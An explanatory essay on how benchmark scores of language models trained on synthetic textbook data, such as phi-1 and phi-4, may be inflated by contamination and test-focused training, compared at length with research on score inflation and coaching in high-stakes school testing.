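# Genuine capability and teaching to the test in models trained on synthetic data

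## What a benchmark score is meant to show

Textbook-style synthetic data consists of lessons, worked examples and exercises that one language model writes and another is trained on. Models trained on such text often score far higher on public tests than other models of their size. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from skill that would carry over to new problems and how much comes from preparation for the tests.

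The best-known case is phi-1, a model for writing short Python programs that Microsoft Research presented in June 2023. It has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even then. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6%, and PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion, solved 35.9%. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote phi-1's synthetic training material, solved 47%. Some larger models scored higher, including GPT-4 at 67% and WizardCoder, with 16 billion parameters, at 57.3%. But phi-1 took only four days to train on eight graphics processors. A year later, Llama 3.1-8B, six times the size of phi-1, solved 34.8%, according to *LNE-Blocking* (2025).

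The phi-1 team raised the worry that the model might have memorised answers from its exercises. Outsiders voiced stronger doubts about its successor, phi-1.5. Susan Zhang posted examples in which phi-1.5 solved mathematics problems formatted as in a benchmark but struggled when the format changed slightly. Pratyush Maini, who describes those examples, was concerned about the 20,000 topics the developers had picked for the synthetic lessons, because a choice of topics can steer training towards a test even if no test questions leak. Maini wrote that textbooks are indeed all you need "if you know which exam you are preparing for", but added that this was not an accusation.

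### How a model is trained and tested

Engineers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In fine-tuning, which is shorter, engineers train it further on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular job. phi-1's pretraining made about eight passes over 7 billion tokens of filtered web code and machine-written textbooks, and the resulting model solved 29% of HumanEval. Seven hours of fine-tuning on short programming exercises raised the score to 50.6%, and most of the argument about phi-1 concerns that increase.

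Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. phi-1 is a distilled model in this broad sense, with GPT-3.5 as its teacher. Researchers still use the method, now with far stronger teachers. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning on test puzzles, then trained Olmo 3, a small model with public training data, on the results.

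A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. HumanEval has 164 questions, each giving the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the program against a set of checks, 7.7 per problem on average. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems on which a single attempt passes every check, so phi-1's 50.6% corresponds to 83 problems. Because some faulty programs pass these checks, a stricter version, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 checks to each problem (*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, 2026).

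OpenAI wrote every problem in HumanEval by hand because its models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, which already held solutions to existing problem sets. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) mentions more than ten public repositories of solutions for the competition site Codeforces alone. The presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in training data is called contamination. Writing new problems prevented it for the models of 2021 but could not for later ones, because OpenAI then put HumanEval on GitHub too.

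### A sample of a larger skill

The target ability, the broad skill that a benchmark samples, is always much larger than the benchmark, because nobody can test a model on every short program it might have to write. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008), a book on school testing, illustrates this with an employer who wants to find the applicants with the strongest vocabularies and tests them on 40 words. In the version of the example in Education Week (2008), a typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, so the test covers about one word in 275. The test still works, provided the employer picks words that some applicants know and others don't. But if somebody teaches every applicant the 40 words just before the test, nearly everyone scores well and really does know those words, while the employer learns almost nothing about their knowledge of the other 10,960.

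The conclusion the employer wanted to draw was invalid, even though the 40 words and the test were fine. This is why Koretz insists that only inferences, not tests, can be valid or invalid. A good statistics exam supports the conclusion that a student knows basic statistics, but gives little support to a conclusion about mathematics in general. Similarly, phi-1's score shows that it solved 83 particular problems. It is a further claim that phi-1 can write other short Python functions, and a larger one still that it is good at programming.

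Each step needs its own assumptions. The smallest step goes from a score on the given questions to the expected score on fresh questions from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three assumptions for this step. The questions must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them. HumanEval meets the third assumption reasonably well. With 164 questions and a score near one half, the standard error is about 4 points, so a lucky draw of questions is unlikely to explain a 17-point lead over StarCoder.

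Independence is much harder to ensure. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that models now train on huge crawls of the web, so whoever runs the test neither knows nor controls what the model has trained on. A worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. A claim about programming ability in general also requires that the questions represent that ability and that the result holds up on other tests of it. Psychologists and education researchers discuss these requirements under the name construct validity.

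### Measuring inflation

Score inflation is the part of a score gain that no gain in the target ability matches. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, had worked out how to think about it in schools long before anyone trained a language model on textbooks. Measuring it takes an audit test: a second test of the same target ability, for which nobody has prepared. If the two tests are equally hard, then

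**score inflation = gain on the public test − gain on the audit test**

In an invented example, a model scores 60 on a public benchmark and 58 on an audit test. After its developers train it further on synthetic exercises, it scores 80 and 66. The public gain is 20 points and the audit gain is 8, so 8 points of the public gain reflect ability and 12 are inflation. (The final scores differ by 14 points, but 2 of those points were there before the extra training.) A buyer who saw only the 80 would overrate the model, but a critic who dismissed the whole gain as inflation would also be wrong, because the model did improve.

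Real cases are less clear than this. The calculation uses four scores, each with its own sampling error, and on tests of HumanEval's length the standard error of those 12 points could reach about 7. A second test that is equally hard and comparably marked is also difficult to find.

phi-1's makers came close to having one. A separate team, with no access to the exercises or the final model, wrote 50 new problems in HumanEval's format. phi-1 scored 52% on them and StarCoder 51%, so a lead of 17 points had shrunk to one. The formula does not apply directly, because GPT-4 graded the new answers and gave credit for near misses, whereas a HumanEval program either passes or fails. The pattern across models is suggestive all the same. The five models that had not trained on the exercises scored 6 to 17 points higher on the new problems than on HumanEval. phi-1 scored 1 point higher, and phi-1-small,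 a version with 350 million parameters that had the same exercises, scored the same on both.

Gunasekar and colleagues read these results as confirming HumanEval's ranking, though StarCoder had overtaken phi-1-small. Inflated HumanEval scores would produce such a pattern. Partial credit could also explain some of it, since it raises scores most where a model fails most, and so could chance, since there were only 50 problems. But phi-1 still matched a model twelve times its size on problems that could not have been in its training data. It may well have been unusually capable and still had an inflated HumanEval score.

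An exam held after a model's training data was collected gives a cleaner check on its ability. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes testing phi-4, a later model in the family, on the AMC mathematics competitions of November 2024, which took place after all its training data had been collected. Phi-4 outscored much larger models there. The report calls fresh data the surest guard against overfitting to a test, which means learning the test's particulars instead of the skill.

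### Three separate questions

Disputes about a high score tend to run three questions together.

Models are sometimes trained on a benchmark's test questions, word for word. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's training sets, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Developers try to prevent this by decontamination, which means searching the training data for test questions and removing them. They usually search for shared strings of text, so they miss semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently but can be solved by the same reasoning. For example, one task in the benchmark MBPP is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contained a function that does exactly this, with different variable names and a different description.

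A model can train on thousands of questions like those in a benchmark without seeing any of the benchmark's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task and does not regard it as cheating. The paper compares it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone do it rather than ban it. The equivalent for language models is train-before-test, which means fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing scores. phi-1 had plainly trained on HumanEval's task, because its exercises also asked it to complete a function from a description. This would be so even if no HumanEval problem had leaked into the exercises.

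To check whether a skill carries over, researchers use a control benchmark, a related test on which a real gain in the target ability should also appear. Sometimes a gain extends only to unseen questions from the same benchmark, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. When they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the held-out half, but stayed flat on TrueDetective, their control.

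This result shows how much the inflation formula depends on the choice of audit test. Inflation is near zero when the audit test is the held-back half of MuSR and near 20 points when it is TrueDetective. Which figure is right depends on whether the target ability is answering MuSR's sort of question or reasoning more generally, and someone has to decide that before doing the subtraction. TrueDetective is also a weak control here. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, while guessing would score about 24%, and a modest improvement could easily fail to show up on a test that hard.

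Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model that saw half the test during training may still be able to solve the other half unaided, while a model whose training data contained none of the test may have a skill that fails once the test problems are put in a different form.

Practice with a test's format can make a score more accurate. In school testing, coaching means teaching the features of a particular test rather than the subject, and Koretz thinks it mostly wastes time or inflates scores. He makes an exception for unfamiliar formats. Young children who have never filled in bubbles on a machine-read answer sheet should practice on one for a few minutes first, or the test will partly measure their confusion about the sheet.

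Language models have a similar problem. Among the 56 models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, many older ones did no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions often raised their accuracy by ten points or more. The researchers also asked MMLU's questions without listing the options, and took the option that the model rated the most likely continuation as its answer. Older models then did about as well as newer ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. Much of what had looked like missing knowledge was therefore trouble with the multiple-choice format.

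The inflation formula gives the wrong answer in such a case. If an older model gains 20 points on multiple-choice questions and nothing on an audit test in the easier format, the formula gives 20 points of inflation, even though the misleading score was the multiple-choice score before the extra training. The formula works only if both tests measured the ability properly before that training began.

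phi-1's jump from 29% to 50.6% is open to the same reading. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that the exercises helped the model to organise what it had already learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning it wrote better code with Pygame, a library for making games that does not appear in the exercises. Their evidence on this point is a handful of examples. *LNE-Blocking* points the other way: its method, which aims to recover the score a model would get without contamination, put phi-1 well below its published result, with a gap of 25%, and the paper calls overfitting a plausible concern. Neither finding is strong enough to say how the 21.6 points divide. A more direct test is to remove the exercises that resemble HumanEval and train the model again, which phi-1's makers also did.

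## Score inflation and coaching in school testing

Education researchers cannot erase what a class has learned and teach it again without the practice questions, so they have had to find other ways to separate learning from test preparation. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, who shaped the early development of standardised achievement tests, warned that when a widely used test carries rewards and penalties, whatever it measures tends "to become the real objective of instruction". American test scores had few consequences then. In the 1970s states began to make diplomas depend on them, in the 1990s some states rewarded or penalised schools for their results, and the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made a version of this a condition of federal aid. Researchers call tests with such consequences high-stakes tests.

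### What teachers do about a test

Daniel Koretz of the Harvard Graduate School of Education has studied the results for more than thirty years. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015), he describes seven responses to pressure for higher scores, from a list he drew up with McCaffrey and Hamilton. Teachers may spend more time on instruction, work harder or find better methods. Supporters of high-stakes testing hope for these three responses, which, at least up to a point, produce learning that would show on any reasonable test of the subject. Teachers may also cheat, which raises scores without teaching students anything.

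The remaining three responses (reallocation, alignment and coaching) are harder to judge. Reallocation means moving time and effort towards the material that a test emphasises. Pupils benefit if teachers make room by dropping something trivial, but if they drop something important that the test doesn't cover, scores rise faster than knowledge of the subject. Only shifts within a subject inflate scores in this way. A school that moves hours from history to mathematics may be making a mistake, but its mathematics scores are not inflated, because its pupils do know more mathematics.

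Alignment means matching lessons to the official standards on which the test is based. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, accepts that there are good reasons to align tests with standards but denies that doing so is enough to prevent score inflation, although many people regard alignment as a safeguard. He describes a school principal who told a Harvard audience that teaching to the test was no problem at her school because the state's test measured important knowledge. Koretz calls this nonsense in a passage that Eduwonkette (2008) quotes in *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*: "Alignment is just reallocation by another name." Even when the tested material is important, the material that teachers cut to make room for it may be important too.

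Coaching can exploit a test's question formats, its marking rules or unimportant details of its content. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise the most common whole-number solutions of Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3:4:5. A pupil who has done so can answer many test questions about right-angled triangles and still be unable to solve one whose two short sides measure 2 and 5. The score then overstates the pupil's knowledge even of the tested topic. After reallocation, pupils do know the tested material as well as their answers suggest, but it is a mistake to assume that they know the untested material equally well.

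### How uneven gains inflate a score

In their 2001 framework, Koretz and colleagues treat a test as a set of performance elements, meaning everything that affects how well somebody does on it. Most elements are parts of the subject, such as fractions. Others, such as skill with multiple-choice questions, have nothing to do with the subject. Each element has a test weight, how strongly the score depends on it, and an inference weight, how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Because tests are short, many elements with a large inference weight have a test weight of zero.

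If both the score and the target ability are weighted averages of the elements, the framework leads to a simple sum:

**score inflation = the sum, over all elements, of (test weight − inference weight) × gain**

Suppose a year of mathematics consists of four equally important topics. The test leaves out one of them, and a tenth of the score depends on skill at eliminating wrong options. Pupils start at 60 on all four topics and on this skill. Over several years, their teachers shift time from the untested topic to the tested ones and drill pupils in eliminating wrong options.

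| Element | Inference weight | Test weight | Before | After | Contribution to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.25 | 0.30 | 60 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Measurement | 0.25 | 0.30 | 60 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Geometry | 0.25 | 0.30 | 60 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Reading graphs (untested) | 0.25 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Eliminating wrong options | 0 | 0.10 | 60 | 90 | 3.0 |
| **Test score** | | | **60** | **72** | |
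| **Target ability** | | | **60** | **65** | **7.0** |

The test score rises by 12 points and the target ability by 5, so 7 points are inflation, 3 from coaching and 4 from reallocation. Most of the damage from reallocation comes from the topic in which pupils got worse, and the results don't show that decline. The National Academies' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) likewise notes that when a test covers three-quarters of a subject, learning in the remaining quarter can stall or decline without the scores showing it.

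Before the teachers changed anything, the score and the ability were both 60, so a validation study would have found nothing wrong with the test. The weights already did not match, but this did no harm while pupils were equally good at everything. This is why Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a survey chapter in the field's standard handbook, consider validity evidence from low-stakes conditions inadequate once a test is used for accountability.

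Koretz argues that the official standards are usually too narrow a basis for choosing the inference weights. He imagines an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three jurisdictions had different mathematics standards, but the employer wants the same mathematics from every hire.

### Checking gains against a second test

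Researchers cannot directly observe the weights and gains in a real classroom, so they compare the high-stakes test with an audit test. The first such study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), used a change of tests in a large, poor, urban school district that the researchers had promised not to name. The district gave its third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986 and a similar commercial test, Test B, from 1987.

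The results are in grade equivalents, which express a score as the school year and month in which it would be typical. The national midpoint for these pupils at the time of testing was 3.7, the seventh month of third grade. In mathematics, the district's median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. Its score fell to 3.7 when the district introduced Test B, then rose to 4.3 by 1990. To anyone following the published results, the district would have seemed to lose half a year's progress and then regain it.

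In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than on the identical test four years earlier. Test B had newer and harder national norms. When the researchers adjusted Test C to norms of about the same age, its median was 3.7, six months below the Test B result. The roughly 750 pupils who took both tests also did worse on Test C, where the median pupil was at the 51st percentile nationally, compared with the 67th on Test B.

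The researchers also wrote an alternative test that matched Test B and the district's curriculum in content but not in format. It included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because pupils anywhere might find these harder, the researchers first calibrated the test against Test B in two other districts. The district's pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics than they had on Test B, and three months lower in reading. It seems they could do some of the mathematics only in Test B's format.

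The reading results were less consistent. The median school's score on Test B rose by only one month between 1987 and 1990, and in 1990 it did about equally well on the two tests. This would be expected if there had been hardly any gain to inflate, although reading scores on Test C had also fallen by four months since 1986. The size of the mathematics gap also varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and the worst case was more than three years lower. Inflation would have left the schools' rankings unchanged if it had added the same amount to every school's score, but the rankings in this district did change.

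Later studies mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of samples of pupils. It works well as an audit test because each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so the test covers far more of the subject than one sitting could. NAEP also gives no results for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. The table compares gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. For comparison, pupils in small classes in a Tennessee study scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than pupils in large ones.

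| Comparison | Gain on the state's own test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade reading, first two years of the programme | about 0.75 | none |
| Texas, fourth-grade reading, 1994–1998 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| 26 states, 2003–2005 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| New York, eighth-grade mathematics, 2005–2009 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 |

In Kentucky, the most telling case, the legislature had required the state tests to reflect the NAEP frameworks, so it is hard to argue that the two were meant to measure different things. The state tests also relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, which reformers hoped would be worth teaching to. There was still a large gap between state and NAEP gains in reading, and also in mathematics, where the state gains were about four times as large after three years.

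The Texas results were known at the time as the "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found that fourth-graders' reading scores had also risen on NAEP, but about as much as in the rest of the country. Their mathematics scores had risen by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP over four years, well ahead of the nation, and by much more on the state test. Texas pupils had made real progress, at least in fourth-grade mathematics, but the state's scores exaggerated it.

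A gap between two trends does not by itself prove inflation. Ho and Polikoff list other possible causes, such as weaker pupils starting to skip the state test but not NAEP, or pupils beginning to try harder on the test that counts. A difference in participation or effort produces such a gap only if it changes over time. If pupils never put much effort into NAEP, as Klein and colleagues point out, their scores will be too low every year but the trend will be unaffected. Koretz acknowledges that most of these studies cannot distinguish between the possible causes, but he thinks inflation is likely where the gap is large and the two tests support similar conclusions. He notes that gaps are common across states but not universal.

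### Predictable questions

Teachers can prepare pupils for a particular test only if they have some idea of what will be on it. New York released all its questions after a single use and wrote new ones every year, but the new ones were often much like the old. One eighth-grade standard required pupils to apply percentages to taxes, interest, discounts, tips and so on. Over five years the state set 12 questions on it. In 11 of them, pupils received a starting amount and a percentage and had to multiply the two, then sometimes add the result to the starting amount or subtract it. Pupils hardly ever had to work backwards.

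In another example, seventh-graders had to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3.2 × 10⁵. Four of the five questions in the first four years listed four numbers and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell the class to pick the number with the highest raised figure and, if there was a tie, to compare the numbers in front. A pupil who follows this rule gets the right answer without knowing what an exponent is.

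The choice of topics was also predictable. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013), as summarised by Koretz, reported that New York's eighth-grade mathematics test covered only 58% of the state's standards over three years, while the Massachusetts test covered 90%. One New York standard, about angles and parallel lines, came up six times in four years, while another, about representing numerical information in different ways, never came up.

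Jennings and Bearak looked for signs that schools had used such patterns. Koretz reports that they found pupils improved more on questions about standards that had carried a high weight in earlier years, as the framework predicts. Better teaching across all standards would have raised performance on the neglected ones too.

Test-makers reuse similar questions because adapting an old question is cheaper than inventing a new one, and because parents and teachers protest when a test surprises them. Similar questions also make scores more comparable from year to year by reducing random error. But reducing random error does not prevent inflation, so a test made of near-copies can give a very precise measure of improvement that is still badly wrong.

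Varying the questions is the obvious remedy for score inflation, and a newer approach also uses variation to measure it. Koretz and Béguin proposed self-monitoring assessments in 2010, in which the live test includes audit questions that cover the usual material in a way pupils could not have anticipated. New York's state tests carried such questions in 2011. Researchers compare pupils' performance on the routine and audit questions. The same pupils answer both on the same morning, so differences in motivation or in who turned up cannot explain a gap, as they might in comparisons with NAEP.

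A gap alone would still not show inflation, because unfamiliar questions may simply be harder, so researchers need to compare schools. If one school does 5 points worse on the audit questions and another does 20 points worse, the difficulty of the questions cannot account for the extra 15. If every school coaches its pupils equally, however, the gap will be the same everywhere, and researchers will need pupils who had no such preparation to see how much of it is inflation.

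### Phelps's objection: cheating and lax security

Richard Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that Koretz and his colleagues have misidentified the cause of score inflation. The title refers to a scandal of the 1980s, when John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, discovered that every state was reporting elementary test scores above the national average. Lake Wobegon is Garrison Keillor's fictional town where all the children are above average. Researchers have often cited Cannell's finding as evidence that high stakes inflate scores.

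Phelps points out that nearly all of Cannell's figures came from tests with no formal consequences for anyone. School districts bought these tests from publishers and ran them themselves. Teachers could look at the questions in advance, give pupils extra time and use the same form year after year. States guarded their high-stakes tests much more carefully, with sealed booklets and outside monitors. South Carolina had strict rules for its graduation exam and loose ones for the commercial test whose scores Cannell found inflated. Phelps concludes that inflation comes from lax security and dishonest educators, whatever the stakes.

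Phelps is right that Cannell's data provide little evidence about high-stakes tests, but they also provide little support for Phelps's own theory that lax security inflates scores. He estimated each state's inflation by taking its score above the national midpoint and correcting for its NAEP result. Inflation averaged 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. But in a regression covering 20 states that included three other factors, tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, contrary to his theory. The p-value was 0.61, so the data are consistent with no effect. Phelps says that this is not a good test of the theory, because states with several testing programmes could choose which one to describe in the survey.

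The regression's strongest result was that low-achieving states had more inflation. Some of that may come from how Phelps measured inflation. He subtracted NAEP results to calculate it and then used NAEP results to predict it, which tends to produce a negative relationship by itself.

The 1991 study offers a better test of his theory because it included a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. About 135 pupils per subject took it a few weeks after the district's own testing. If teachers had leaked the live questions or corrected the answer sheets, scores on the parallel form should have dropped. They stayed within one month, or two percentile points, of the official results. The benefit of sitting a similar test twice could have masked a leak, and the sample was small. But leaked questions seem unlikely to explain a gap of six or seven months between Test B and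 the others.

Phelps questions whether the original test had high stakes, since pupils did just as well on the parallel form, when nothing depended on the result. The pressure probably fell on teachers rather than on eight-year-olds. Koretz says that teachers in the district felt strong pressure to raise scores, though they did not face the formal sanctions that became common later. "High-stakes" is therefore a loose description, and Phelps is right to complain that the 1991 paper never explains who perceived the stakes or why.

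He also complains that the study appeared only as a conference paper of preliminary findings, and that nobody can replicate it because the district and the tests are still secret. He asks why two tests from different publishers should give the same result, especially when the curriculum may have changed between 1986 and 1990. That doubt is reasonable for Test C, but it does not apply to the alternative test, which the researchers had matched to the district's curriculum.

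Jennings and Bearak's finding is also hard to explain by cheating, because a teacher who had seen this year's paper would have no reason to favour the topics of previous years. Cheating is harder to rule out in the state comparisons. Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating there, so fraud may explain part of the Texas gap. Lax security probably inflates scores wherever it exists, and it surely played a large part in the Lake Wobegon results, but tighter security would not prevent reallocation or coaching.

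### Why short courses do so little

Phelps's second argument is that direct experiments on coaching find very small effects. Most of this evidence concerns the SAT, the American college admissions test. Companies that sell preparation courses used to advertise large gains, often by comparing a practice test before the course with the real test after it. That comparison credits the course with gains from anything else that happened in between, and from having taken the test before.

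Controlled studies compare coached pupils with similar uncoached pupils. Betsy Becker's review of 21 such comparisons, as Phelps reports it, put the average benefit at 0.09 standard deviations on the SAT's verbal section and 0.16 on its mathematics section, or about 9 and 16 points. Practice on sample questions was the most effective part of the coaching. Donald Powers and Donald Rock studied a revised version of the SAT in the late 1990s and again found minimal effects. Powers also noticed that more rigorous studies tended to find smaller effects.

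A much larger study, *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023), followed 120,384 pupils who took the SAT or its preliminary version, the PSAT, in each of the last four years of school. Few families would pay for coaching before the early tests, which count for little, so effective coaching should produce faster improvement before the final one. The study found similar improvement in both periods. Only 3.4% of pupils from well-off families and 1.1% of those from poor families improved by more than expected. The College Board, which owns the SAT, paid for the research, and the study had to infer coaching from family background and timing. It is good evidence against large gains being common, but a typical benefit of 10 or 20 points would not have been noticeable.

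These studies measure how much coaching raises a score, but not whether the increase is inflation. The same doubt applies when people score higher on a retake, since they may have learned something in the meantime or become quicker at working out what kind of answer is expected. An audit test, ideally in a different format, is needed to tell which.

A preparation course adds about a tenth of a standard deviation to scores, while Kentucky's reading scores pulled away from NAEP by three-quarters of one. The two figures measure different things. A course lasts hours or weeks and comes on top of a decade of schooling, and the benefit of each additional hour shrinks quickly. Phelps quotes Powers's observation that the time needed for much larger gains approaches that of full-time schooling. Teachers have that much time. They can shape an entire year around a test, and the next teacher can do it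 again.

Unlike an evening course, a school can also take time away from the parts of a subject that the test leaves out. In the invented example above, the neglected topic accounted for more than a third of the inflation. Teachers also get better at predicting a test's questions over the years. State results compare this year's fourth-graders with earlier ones, so scores can rise even if no child spends longer on preparation.

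The comparison groups differ too. Pupils without a paid SAT course can still practise on free sample questions, so a controlled study measures only what the course adds to that practice. The small SAT effects show that brief coaching for one well-known exam does not achieve much, and are therefore compatible with heavy score inflation on state tests.

### How far the comparison with models goes

The school evidence fits language models well in several respects. A benchmark is usually even more predictable than a state test. New York wrote new questions every year, whereas HumanEval has kept the same ones since 2021. The pressure is also similar. Laboratories aren't shut down for poor benchmark results, but publicity was enough to inflate scores in the 1991 district, where schools weren't shut down either.

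Koretz's categories also apply to models, although it is the developers who respond to the test, not the model. Test questions in the training data correspond to a leaked exam paper. Choosing the topics of synthetic lessons to suit a benchmark is a form of reallocation, and exercises in the benchmark's format can amount to coaching. Phelps's dispute with Koretz also has a close counterpart, since decontamination is a kind of test security. If the school evidence is a guide, decontamination will deal with leaked questions but leave other inflation in place. The 1991 pupils did as well on fresh Test B questions as on the official ones, but much worse on Test C. Spiesberger and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 3, which improved on unseen MuSR questions but not on their control benchmark.

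SAT coaching has small effects partly because pupils have limited time and patience. A developer can train a model on millions of generated practice questions, and phi-1 gained more than 20 points from only seven hours of fine-tuning on its exercises. So the small effects of SAT courses don't show that practice has small effects on models. Reallocation may also differ. A school day has a fixed length, so more of one topic means less of another, while a developer can add exercises to the training data without removing anything. A small model may still learn less of something else because its capacity is limited.

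Test-makers also know roughly which human skills tend to occur together. A pupil who can solve a problem in one layout can usually solve it in a slightly different one, so a test does not need to include every layout. Susan Zhang's examples suggest that this did not hold for phi-1.5. If so, an audit test for a model has to vary its questions more than one for children.

In other ways models are much easier to study. Boredom does not lower a model's score on a test that doesn't count, and if developers keep its parameters fixed and give it each question separately, taking one test cannot improve its score on the next. This removes most of the rival explanations that complicate comparisons with NAEP. Researchers can also write a fresh audit test when they need one, as they did with GSM1k for school arithmetic, or give every model the same practice before comparing them, which no state could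 do with its pupils. The 1991 team had to reconstruct the effect of four years of teaching from the tests the district had used. A developer who suspects that certain exercises inflated a score can remove them, retrain the model from the same starting point and see how much of the gain remains.

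## How textbook-style training data is written, and the phi-1 removal experiment

Gunasekar and colleagues tested the effect of removing the phi-1 exercises that most resembled HumanEval problems. The interpretation of their result depends partly on how they had produced the exercises, because a benchmark can influence training data at several points even if nobody copies a question.

### Where phi-1's lessons and exercises came from

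The researchers started with over 35 million files of public Python code from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed programs, and StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They thought most of it would be poor teaching material. Many programs make no sense without other files, many do little more than set constants, and the interesting algorithms are often inside long, badly documented functions. So the researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner, then trained a simple classifier to predict the ratings of the rest. They kept about 6 billion of the 35 billion tokens.

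GPT-3.5 then wrote a little under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, which mix explanation with short programs. One passage explains what a singular matrix is and gives a function that checks for one. A language model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to write similar lessons, so the researchers varied the topic and the intended audience. They withheld some details of the method as proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a benchmark influenced the choice of topics.

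The last dataset contained about 880,000 exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5 and totalling 180 million tokens. The exercises have the same layout as HumanEval questions. In one, the function has to list the letters of a word that a player has not yet guessed. The shared layout was deliberate, at least in the sense that Gunasekar and colleagues wanted the model to practise this kind of task.

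The exercises added about 25 points to the 350-million-parameter version's HumanEval score, while the textbooks the paper is named for added about 2. The model levelled off at 12% when trained on unfiltered code. Filtered code raised the score to 18% with less than half as much training, the textbooks raised it to 20%, and the exercises then raised it to 45%.

Test questions can also enter the training data through the teacher model's memory. HumanEval had been on GitHub for more than a year when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 may have trained on it, and a model that remembers a question can produce something close to it without being asked to. Even a teacher with no memory of HumanEval would reproduce a good part of it by accident in 880,000 beginners' exercises, because there are only so many simple things to do with a list of numbers or a string of letters.

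A benchmark can also affect which version of a model developers publish. During fine-tuning, the phi-1 team saved the model every 1,000 steps, six times in all, and kept the best version. They do not say how they chose it. If they used HumanEval, the published score of 50.6% is slightly inflated by luck.

### phi-4's larger pipeline

By late 2024, when Microsoft presented phi-4, the method had grown to 50 types of synthetic data and about 400 billion tokens. phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and its teacher model was GPT-4o. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes how each type starts from seeds, which are pieces of existing material that a model turns into synthetic data.

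Some seeds are passages from web pages, books and code, which the developers chose for their facts and reasoning. Others are questions from websites and forums. To filter these by difficulty, the developers had a model answer each question several times. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, or as too hard or too vague if none did. For the remaining questions, they used the most common answer as the solution.

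Question seeds are probably the easiest way for test material to get in. People who compile benchmarks often take questions from the web, as they did for MMLU, and variants of some tests circulate on sites such as Hugging Face. phi-4's developers checked for overlap with 20 benchmarks by searching for shared sequences of 13 and 7 words. One question they caught is about a boat crew whose average weight rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces an oarsman who weighs 53 kg. The benchmark question gives the number of oarsmen and asks for the new man's weight, and the training question does the reverse. The search found the pair only because both contain the same long phrase. It would have missed a version about sacks on a lorry, and the report concedes that the method does not work against rephrasing.

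A model then rewrites the seeds as exercises, discussions or reasoning tasks. For code, it can take an existing program and write the instruction that would call for it. For some types of data, the model also criticises and improves its own draft over several rounds. In one published example, it turns a passage about genes and stress into a reading question with four possible answers. It then judges that the wrong answers are not misleading enough and that the question requires too little outside knowledge, and tries again. The result looks a lot like a question from MMLU or from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, though it can be produced without copying one.

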